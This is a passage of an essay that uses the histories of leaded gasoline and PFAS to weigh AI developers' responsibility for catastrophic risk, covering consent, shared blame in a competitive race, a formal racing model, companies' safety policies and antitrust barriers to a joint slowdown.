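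In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Seven men had already died at two other plants. Workers called the additive "loony gas", but a supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane "because they worked too hard". Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of journalists and blamed the victims for ignoring instructions.

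The public faced a different danger, from small amounts of lead in car exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop very gradually. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he expected leaded gasoline to be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

The Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil, suspended sales of leaded gasoline in May 1925. That month the Surgeon General brought industry representatives, labor leaders and health experts together in Washington. Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, made the argument that decided the matter (Nriagu 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”*). He promised that Ethyl would stop selling leaded gasoline immediately if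 anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable product on the basis of opinion. A New York hospital doctor proposed instead that the companies keep the fuel off the market until someone had shown that it was not poisonous.

Kehoe's rule prevailed in January 1926, when a committee of medical experts found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. The committee also warned that widespread use might create dangers that its short study could not detect, and asked that the investigation continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for further studies and left them to the industry. The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. For about four decades, he and his colleagues did most of the American research on the dangers of lead.

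Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb, who noticed that Kehoe's rule suited Ethyl whether or not the fuel was harmful. If it was harmless, Ethyl could go on selling it, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the harm during the long time it took to prove this.

Part of what Kehoe said was reasonable. Society can't give up a useful product over every suspicion, and the critics of 1925 had hardly any measurements of ordinary exhaust. But a company's promise to stop when someone finds evidence of harm offers little protection if the company controls the search for that evidence. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their own models, although some let outsiders such as METR examine part of it.

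### Were there alternatives to lead?

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, lead was the only additive that could reduce engine knock. Three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene also reduced it. A blend with 10% to 20% alcohol worked as well as lead, and drivers in Europe and Latin America already used such fuels. In September 1925 Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately to General Motors that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to leaded gasoline at preventing knock.

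Benzene, one of the alternatives to lead, causes cancer, and Kovarik quotes a 1986 textbook that still said nobody had found a cost-effective substitute. But the Ford Motor Company told a member of the Surgeon General's committee that alcohol cost between 10 and 20 cents a gallon to produce. At that price, the alcohol in a 10% blend would have cost one to two cents per gallon of fuel, compared with about one cent for lead, and it would have replaced a tenth of the gasoline.

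Ford competed with General Motors, so its estimate may have been optimistic. Alcohol would also have been hard to supply. Midgley hoped to sell leaded fuel to a fifth of the market at a profit of 3 cents a gallon, or $36 million a year, which implies sales of 1.2 billion gallons a year. Distillers would have had to make 120 million gallons of alcohol a year to supply that fifth alone with a 10% blend. The alternatives to leaded fuel would have taken effort to develop, but General Motors and Standard Oil told the government that there were none.

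The companies sold a known poison without first testing what it would do to the public, and they misled officials about the alternatives, so they would have deserved blame in 1925 even if the exhaust had later turned out to be harmless.

### Clair Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, came across lead pollution while using lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he realized that earlier scientists had mistaken polluted levels of lead for natural ones.

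In 1965, Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter, while city air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much. Forty years earlier, a member of the Surgeon General's committee had tentatively estimated that traffic would expose people to only 0.02 micrograms per cubic meter, relying on a test by Ethyl in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine.

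Kehoe said that lead in the body was natural and did no harm below a certain threshold. Patterson replied that a level could be typical without being natural or safe, and that amounts below the threshold might do damage that doctors could not detect. Patterson lost research funding for this and nearly lost his job. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that the more lead the teeth contained, the worse the children did at school.

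The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on lead in gasoline in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that few published studies supported a limit at the time. The agency thought the law allowed it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but in 1976 the full appeals court sided with the EPA. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution limits, so General Motors no longer wanted it in gasoline.

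Nearly all the lead was gone from American gasoline by 1986. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, asked why adding the lead took two years and removing it took 60. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002, and that the last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

### How much harm did it do?

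McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans had lost to lead. They used national blood tests from 1976 onward and estimated earlier levels from how much leaded gasoline Americans had burned. More than 170 million people alive in 2015 had had lead levels in early childhood above the 2015 threshold for medical concern. The population had lost about 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each, and people born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9. These totals include the effects of lead from paint and pipes, but gasoline was the main source for most of the period.

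UNEP estimates that ending leaded gasoline worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Such estimates are very uncertain. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* attributes about 1.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes in 2021 to lead from all sources, but its uncertainty range runs from below zero to 3.1 million. The evidence that lead harms children's brains is much stronger than the evidence for any particular death toll.

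In Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024), Aaron Reuben, who helped study the IQ losses, compares lead's effect on most people's mental health to a low-grade fever. A child who lost five IQ points could never have known it, and so could not have sued Ethyl over it. When a product harms nearly everyone slightly, there may be no unharmed group to compare them with and no victim with an obvious complaint.

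### PFAS, the chemicals in almost everyone's blood

PFAS are a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in nonstick pans, fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. DuPont used one of them, PFOA (also called C8), to make Teflon in West Virginia. 3M made PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, which it used in its Scotchgard fabric protector.

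Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, examined 39 company documents dating from 1961 to 2006. They found that by 1970 the companies knew PFAS to be "highly toxic when inhaled", and that company studies had found harmful effects at least 21 years before public ones reported them. The documents came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, so they probably show the companies at their worst. Even so, Gaber and colleagues found no sign in them that the companies had paid for favorable research, as tobacco companies did, and the main offense was keeping quiet about the harm they knew of.

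In 1975 two university scientists told 3M that they had found apparently industrial fluorine compounds in samples from blood banks. 3M soon found such compounds in its own workers. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* notes that 3M researchers also detected PFOA and PFOS in fish in the 1970s. DuPont found PFOA in tap water near its factory in 1984 but did not warn the people drinking it.

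The chemicals reached those people because DuPont released PFOA into the air and the Ohio River, and it seeped from there into the groundwater. According to the Vermont Department of Health, local residents had an average of 83 micrograms per liter in their blood, compared with 2 to 5 in the United States as a whole. Everyone else absorbed smaller amounts from food, water and household products. PFAS barely break down, and PFOA stays in the body for years. More than 90% of pregnant American women still had PFOA and PFOS in their bodies after manufacturers had phased them out.

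The Tennants, a farming family, sued DuPont in 1998 over chemical waste on their land, and the case uncovered the company's documents. Local residents then brought a class action, which ended in an unusual settlement in 2005. DuPont agreed to pay for three independent epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel, to find out which diseases PFOA had probably caused. It also agreed that in later lawsuits by those residents, it would not dispute that PFOA could cause the diseases on the panel's list.

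Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), three of whom led the panel's work, describe it in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health*. The panel had blood measurements from 69,000 people. It used factory emissions and residents' past addresses to estimate how much PFOA they had absorbed over the years, and ran 11 studies. By 2012 it had found a "probable link" (a connection that was more likely than not) between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

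In 2020, Steenland and colleagues still called the evidence limited. They thought it had become somewhat stronger for kidney cancer and weaker for thyroid disease. Under Kehoe's rule, DuPont could have used those doubts to delay paying for decades. The settlement prevented this by fixing in advance who would judge the evidence and how much would be enough.

| Payment | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
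| DuPont's 2005 settlement with the EPA for not reporting what it knew | $16.5 million | The government and environmental projects |
| Injury claims after the panel's findings | $671 million | More than 3,500 people |
| 3M's settlement with public water systems, 2023 | About $10.3 billion | Water suppliers |
| Settlement by DuPont and two related companies, 2023 | About $1.2 billion | Water suppliers |

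The penalty was less than 2% of the $1 billion a year DuPont was earning from products made with PFOA. The injury claims averaged about $190,000 each. The water settlements will help pay for filters, but hundreds of millions of people with a little PFAS in their blood have received nothing.

### Closer to AI than tobacco, but still different

| | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | PFAS | AI catastrophe |
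|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people opt out? | Mostly | No | Barely | No |
| Who was at risk? | Smokers and people near them | Almost everyone | Almost everyone | Everyone |
| How useful was the product? | Not very | Very, but substitutes existed | Very, for some purposes | Possibly extremely |
| How fast was the harm? | Slow | Slow | Slow | Possibly sudden |
| Could outsiders measure it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in advance |
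| What did the companies do? | Denied it | Denied it | Kept quiet | Warned about it |

Nriagu contrasts lead with tobacco because smoking is voluntary, whereas few people chose to breathe exhaust. A person who gave up driving in 1970 still inhaled as much lead as the neighbors, and nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe either. Critics who compare AI developers with cigarette makers therefore understate one of their best points, which is that the risk is involuntary. Leaded gasoline was also useful, and its makers still did wrong, so a product's usefulness is not a complete defense.

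Leaded gasoline poisoned people slowly enough that the world had time to stop using it. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, found that average blood lead fell in every country they examined as lead was removed from gasoline. An AI catastrophe might happen too quickly for this kind of correction.

The risk from AI can also fall on everyone at once rather than on each person separately. If a pollutant gives each of eight billion people a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, about eight million will die, and the survivors can count them and demand compensation. If an AI system instead has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is the same, but 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies and the developer appears to have done nothing wrong. No blood test can show that someone has been exposed to this risk, whereas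 Patterson could prove that people had lead in their bodies.

AI developers have concealed less about their risks than DuPont did. Their general warnings give the public a chance to respond, which the neighbors of DuPont's factory never had. But warning the public is not the same as getting its permission, and it is hard to say who could give permission for everyone.

### Who could consent for everyone?

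Medicine requires informed consent, so a doctor must explain an operation and the patient can refuse it. Green (2023) points out in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but nobody asks the pedestrians it might hit.

Giving every person a veto would stop almost any large project. If a new airport affects 10,000 people and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But as Häggström notes, Hansson argued in 2006 that any weaker rule leaves some people unable to opt out, so it isn't really informed consent. Vetoes can also protect dangerous products. Ethyl's shareholders would have blocked the phase-out of leaded gasoline if everyone affected by it had held a veto.

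Purchases of AI products show that many customers find them useful, but they don't show that everyone exposed to the risks has accepted them, as a developer might argue. Drivers bought leaded gasoline because each of them got the whole benefit of a smoother engine and breathed only a tiny share of the lead from it. Their purchases did not show that people without cars agreed to breathe the rest. Even a customer who pays for help with email has not agreed to the training of a much more dangerous model next year.

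**Democratic authorization.** Green thinks elected representatives should decide whether to accept risks on the public's behalf, since asking everyone individually is impractical. Voters already accept risks this way when a legislature approves a power station or sets a speed limit. Opponents still face the risk, but they had a say and can try to reverse the decision. Häggström argues that democratic consent to advanced AI would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition held.

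Leaded gasoline shows why voters and officials have to be well informed. The Surgeon General's committee gave the fuel something like official approval, but the companies had already denied that there were alternatives, and the committee's main evidence on exhaust was Ethyl's own test. Approval obtained this way doesn't excuse the companies. A legislature's failure to ban a product is an even weaker excuse, because legislators may not have taken up the question yet.

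**Fair exchange of risks.** In his paper on ethical criteria for accepting risk, Hansson proposes that a person's right not to be exposed to a risk can be overridden, even without their consent, if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, other drivers endanger you, but you may drive too and endanger them to the same degree, and most people are better off than if nobody could drive. People can also exchange different risks, and someone who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

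Under this test, unlike adding up everyone's welfare, one person's gain can't make up for another's loss. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and a new technology carries a 1% risk of killing them all at once. If it goes well, the richest tenth gain five years and everybody else gains 0.2 years.

| | Expected years without it | Expected years with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 40 | 0.99 × 45 = 44.55 | +4.55 |
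| Everyone else | 40 | 0.99 × 40.2 = 39.80 | −0.20 |
| Average | 40 | 40.27 | +0.27 |

The average person gains about three months, so the technology is acceptable on a calculation of total welfare. It fails Hansson's test because nine people out of ten lose. Each of them gains two and a half months but would need about five to avoid a net loss.

Leaded gasoline fails this test, since children and people without cars breathed the lead and got much less of the benefit. Even drivers got a bad deal if alcohol could have made the same engines possible. Frontier AI could pass if its benefits were large enough and reached nearly everyone. But the risks are less mutual than in driving, because an ordinary person doesn't impose any comparable risk on a developer. Somebody also has to judge whether each person gets a good deal while experts still disagree about the size of both the risk and the benefits.

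Hansson's test is probably the best of the four standards for judging whether a risk is fair, but it leaves open who should apply it. Developers who apply it themselves will be judging an arrangement from which they profit. The test therefore works best together with democratic authorization, so that public officials check the developers' calculations and voters can remove the officials.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

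Polls give developers little reason to assume that the public agrees with what they are doing. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

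Someone can worry about a technology and still want it, just as many people fear surgery but have the operation, so these answers are not a refusal of consent. A respondent who answered "too fast" could want a global pause, or could only mean that the office software changes too often. None of the questions described a particular model together with its risks, its benefits, and what would happen if the developer waited.

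Favorable polls would not be consent either. If a survey found that 80% of patients would accept an operation, a surgeon still couldn't perform it on someone who had not agreed. People who answer a poll aren't deciding anything, and they can't hold the developer to any conditions. Polls are more useful as evidence against a company that claims to be giving the public what it wants. A developer that cites public demand for its products should also explain why it is ignoring the public's view of how fast it is developing AI.

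### People in countries with no say

American elections, however well run, leave out about 96% of humanity. Voters in Ghana or Peru can't remove the officials who regulate OpenAI, and people outside China have no influence over the rules for DeepSeek. Many countries have no frontier AI developer and little bargaining power over the countries that do.

Most rich countries had banned leaded gasoline by the 1980s, but drivers in poor countries went on burning it for another two decades or more. In 2010 Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. People in those countries had even less say over the lead in their air than Americans had in 1925.

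Developers can reply that people everywhere would benefit from AI. A cure for malaria would help Ghana far more than the United States, and a poor country with too few doctors might gain more from an AI doctor than a rich country would. Opinion abroad gives this reply some support. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. If Americans halted AI, they would also be deciding for people who never elected them.

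Under Hansson's test, those benefits could justify the risk only if they actually arrived. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore commit to sharing them, for example by supplying medical models cheaply to poor countries, rather than leave it to the market. Even if the benefits arrive, a developer wrongs people by risking their lives without giving them a say, just as someone who gambles with your savings without asking wrongs you even if the bet pays off.

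International agreements could give other governments some influence, though their citizens would have to trust those governments to represent them. Ghana's phase-out of leaded gasoline shows what such influence can achieve. According to UNEP, Ghana worked with neighboring countries, publicized tests that found high levels of lead in people's blood, and cleared its own fuel supply of leaded gasoline. By 2006 all of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using it. Those governments could protect their people by refusing to let the product in, but no country can block a catastrophe that begins in a data center abroad by banning imports.

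## One company's blame for a danger created by a race

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would keep training more capable models, and people in Ghana and Peru would still bear the risk without a say in it. A developer can therefore answer much of the criticism by pointing to its competitors. The danger from AI is a joint harm, meaning a harm or risk that several agents produce together, possibly without any one of them being necessary.

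Developers use the competition to defend themselves in two ways. The replacement defense is that someone else would build the technology anyway, so one company's decision makes no difference. The careful-firm defense is the further claim that a cautious company makes the industry safer by taking part, so its departure would increase the danger.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they wanted the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI, and they said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but one that did so by itself would fall behind.

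The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons might say that another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he accepted that the excuse could work if the replacement would do the same thing and nothing else would change. But refusing usually has side effects. The replacement may be slower or less talented, and a public refusal may influence other scientists.

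A frontier developer that closed would be hard to replace exactly. Rivals could hire its staff and rent its data centers, but that would take time, and the closure would be a powerful public warning. Even one employee's departure can serve as a warning. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a great deal of attention to the danger, even though the company could find someone else to do his work.

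Glover also considered people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. On their next visit, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. The villagers go just as hungry, although each bandit can say that nobody notices one missing bean. Glover replied that taking a hundredth of a lunch from 100 people does as much harm as taking one whole lunch. Similarly, a developer that adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of human extinction adds 800,000 expected deaths, even if it thinks the added risk is negligible.

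### The case for a careful company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest version of the careful-firm defense. He argues that Anthropic reduces the risk from the whole industry by showing that responsible practices are possible and making other companies want to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Amodei also asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do.

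Bernard Williams invented a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. He can take a job at a laboratory that develops them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning gave too little weight to George's convictions and to the difference between what George does and what he fails to stop others from doing.

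George can protect people by working slowly, but Amodei thinks Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is in the lead, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If George could influence his colleagues only by being the best weapons scientist in the laboratory, his reason for taking the job would be much weaker.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes roughly this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic induces others to compete on capability as well as safety, and that the level of safety Anthropic calls "the top" is woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

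The careful-firm defense therefore holds only if Anthropic reduces the risk from its rivals by more than it adds by speeding them up and building its own models. Amodei's account of recruitment is plausible, but he has more reason than anyone to believe it, and nobody has measured the net effect.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each meant to be the careful company, and each added a competitor to the race. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google controlling the technology. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. In 2023, Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to its competitors.

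### Three companies and a 12% risk

Suppose companies A, B and C together create a 12% risk of human extinction, which would disappear if all three stopped. If A left the industry, the risk might fall to 11% because there would be one fewer competitor. It might stay at 12% because B and C would take over A's staff and customers. Or it might rise to 13% because B and C would no longer have a careful rival to copy.

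There are at least three ways to judge A:

| If A left, the risk would be | 11% | 12% | 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A is responsible for 4 points | A is responsible for 4 points | A is responsible for 4 points |
| Marginal effect | A adds 1 point | A adds nothing | A removes 1 point |
| Participation | A shares in a joint wrong | A shares in a joint wrong | A takes part, but may be justified |

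Dividing the risk equally is a poor guide to what A should do. Derek Parfit showed why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about 100 trapped miners. Four people can save them by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. If you count your share of the rescue as 25 lives, you will join it, and the ten will die even though the miners would have been saved without you. In the same way, if A's departure would raise the risk to 13%, A would cause 80 million expected deaths by leaving to avoid its 4-point share.

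Judging each company by its marginal effect is a better guide to what it should do, but can leave nobody to blame. Suppose the risk would stay at 12% whichever one of the three companies left. Each could truthfully say that it made no difference, although together they would be exposing everyone to a 12% chance of death. Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person changes whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On his account, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which in this case means all three companies.

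Julia Nefsky has raised a problem for answers like this one. A company can admit that the three of them are doing wrong together and still ask why it should stop if stopping would achieve nothing. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a good result even if the result would have been the same without it. The act can help if, when the person acts, the result is still in doubt and could fail partly because too few people act that way. Voting is an example. A slowdown in AI needs several companies to take part, and nobody yet knows whether enough of them will. On Nefsky's view, A helps by slowing down now, even if B and C would have slowed down anyway or never would have.

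How A's departure would change the risk is the best guide to whether it should leave, but who took part in creating the danger is a better guide to who is responsible for it. If A's departure would raise the risk from 12% to 13%, A should stay. It would still have to justify its part in creating the 12% risk, and its good influence on others would not excuse it for omitting a precaution it could have taken.

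A doesn't know which of the three outcomes is correct. If it gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, from the lowest risk to the highest, the expected risk after it leaves is 11.7%, so leaving would prevent 24 million expected deaths. If it reverses those probabilities, leaving would cause 24 million expected deaths. The decision depends on how A rates its own influence, and A's owners have billions of dollars at stake in a favorable rating. Developers can't all be more careful than average, but Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.

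### Courts and harm with several possible causes

Judith Sindell developed a malignant tumor and blamed it on DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had sold the drug. Decades later she couldn't find out which of them had made her mother's pills, and courts normally dismiss a lawsuit if the victim can't identify who injured her.

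In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that Judith Sindell, who could not trace the DES pills her mother took to a manufacturer, could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills. If 1,000 women had claims worth $1 million each, a company with a fifth of the market would pay $200 million, roughly what it would have owed if the women had been able to trace every pill.

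Market-share liability fits DES well because every company sold practically the same drug. In 2001 New York's highest court refused to extend it to handguns, partly because gun makers sold different products in different ways and so did not all create the same amount of risk. AI developers differ at least as much, and a company with few customers could create most of the danger with a model it never released.

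The uncertainty also has a different source. Sindell could not identify the company that had injured her, but each company's pills did their harm separately. After an AI catastrophe, investigators might know whose model caused it and still disagree about how much pressure from rivals had made that company rush.

A street-racing case is closer to that problem. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two teenagers were racing on a public road in Delaware when one of them hit an oncoming car. The other, Robert Bierczynski, stopped without hitting anything. Delaware's highest court held him liable as well, because everyone in such a race shares responsibility for injuries to outsiders.

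*Bierczynski* shows that competitors can share the blame for a danger. They don't need to have planned the harm together, as the tobacco companies planned their deception. AI developers can still point out that training models is legal and useful, whereas racing on a public road is neither. They can also argue that a careful developer makes others more careful, which is hard to say of a street racer.

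### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, c, picked at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its speed is c − s.
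3. The fastest team builds powerful AI before anyone else. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.
4. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose μ is 2 and e is 1, so that each team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

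When teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety, s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, d, its chance of winning rises by about d/μ, however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters to that team only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so a team with more rivals loses less by lowering its safety. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(n × e), or 2/n in this example.

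If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), which here is c/n. Weaker teams take bigger risks to make up for their lack of skill. When teams know everyone's skill, the team in second place will abandon all its precautions if that lets it win. The leader can then keep its safety level only as high as its lead over that team, up to complete safety.

These formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

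| Teams | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more information both make the race more dangerous here, but neither result holds in every case. Adding a third team slightly reduces the risk, from about 39% to 37.5%, when μ is 1, teams know only their own skill, and they hardly mind losing to one another (e = 0.1). The most skilled of three teams is likely to be better than the most skilled of two, and there is little hostility to make it hurry. A company could therefore make the race safer by joining it, but only under favorable conditions.

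The model partly supports the careful-firm defense, because a company with a long lead can use some of it to work on safety. A company with a narrow lead can't do this without losing the race, and several developers are now close together. The finding about information also suggests that boasting about test scores could be dangerous, since close competitors may respond by hurrying.

The percentages mean little because the model assumes that there is only one winner, that the losers cause no danger, and that nobody can make a binding agreement. Real developers release one AI system after another, and they would need information about each other to check that everyone was keeping to an agreed slowdown. The model is most useful for showing that sensible people can choose a race they would all prefer to avoid. It does not show that they have no alternative, because real companies, unlike the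 teams in the model, can negotiate.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several developers' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the decision, and to relax its requirements only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) likewise made some of the company's protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

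Anthropic's policy used to have a similar exception. If a competitor was about to build a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its standards, because it would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise not to train a model unless it already had adequate safeguards for it. It reasoned in part that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe.

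This is the marginal-effect argument, and it has the same weakness in a company policy as in philosophy. Suppose C drops a safeguard. B decides that copying C would add little to the danger C has already created, and A then reasons the same way about B and C. Each step may look small, but the industry's standards fall to the level of its least careful member. OpenAI's condition about overall risk helps only if the company accounts for how its rivals are likely to respond.

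Conditions can also make companies more careful. Felstead quotes a June 2026 essay in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is better than refusing to slow down at all, but the company did not promise to do it. If every company waits for the others to begin, none will slow down, even though none has broken its word.

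### Attempts to slow down together

Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 12, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favorably the same day. In his September essay, Amodei had argued that developers would not lose their commercial position in a coordinated slowdown, but he acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support.

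Antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition, is an obstacle to a joint pause by AI developers. As Felstead explains, American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause could look like one of these. Even if judges did weigh the benefits, they might not count safety among them. In 1978 engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

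The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one company's model fails, that company stops work on it and the others stop developing similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but high if they sign a formal agreement, because the commitments and checks that would make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement to limit output.

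Within a week, on September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of products that customers pay for. The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Altman had said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption, and his policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

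Few people outside the industry wanted to give it a broad antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

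Antitrust law explains well why companies have no binding agreement, but it is a poor excuse for a single company's conduct, because a company can legally slow down alone or ask Congress to slow everyone down. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

The White House chose a voluntary approach instead. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers of checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called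 the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and its checks cover how companies supervise their models rather than how fast they build them. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

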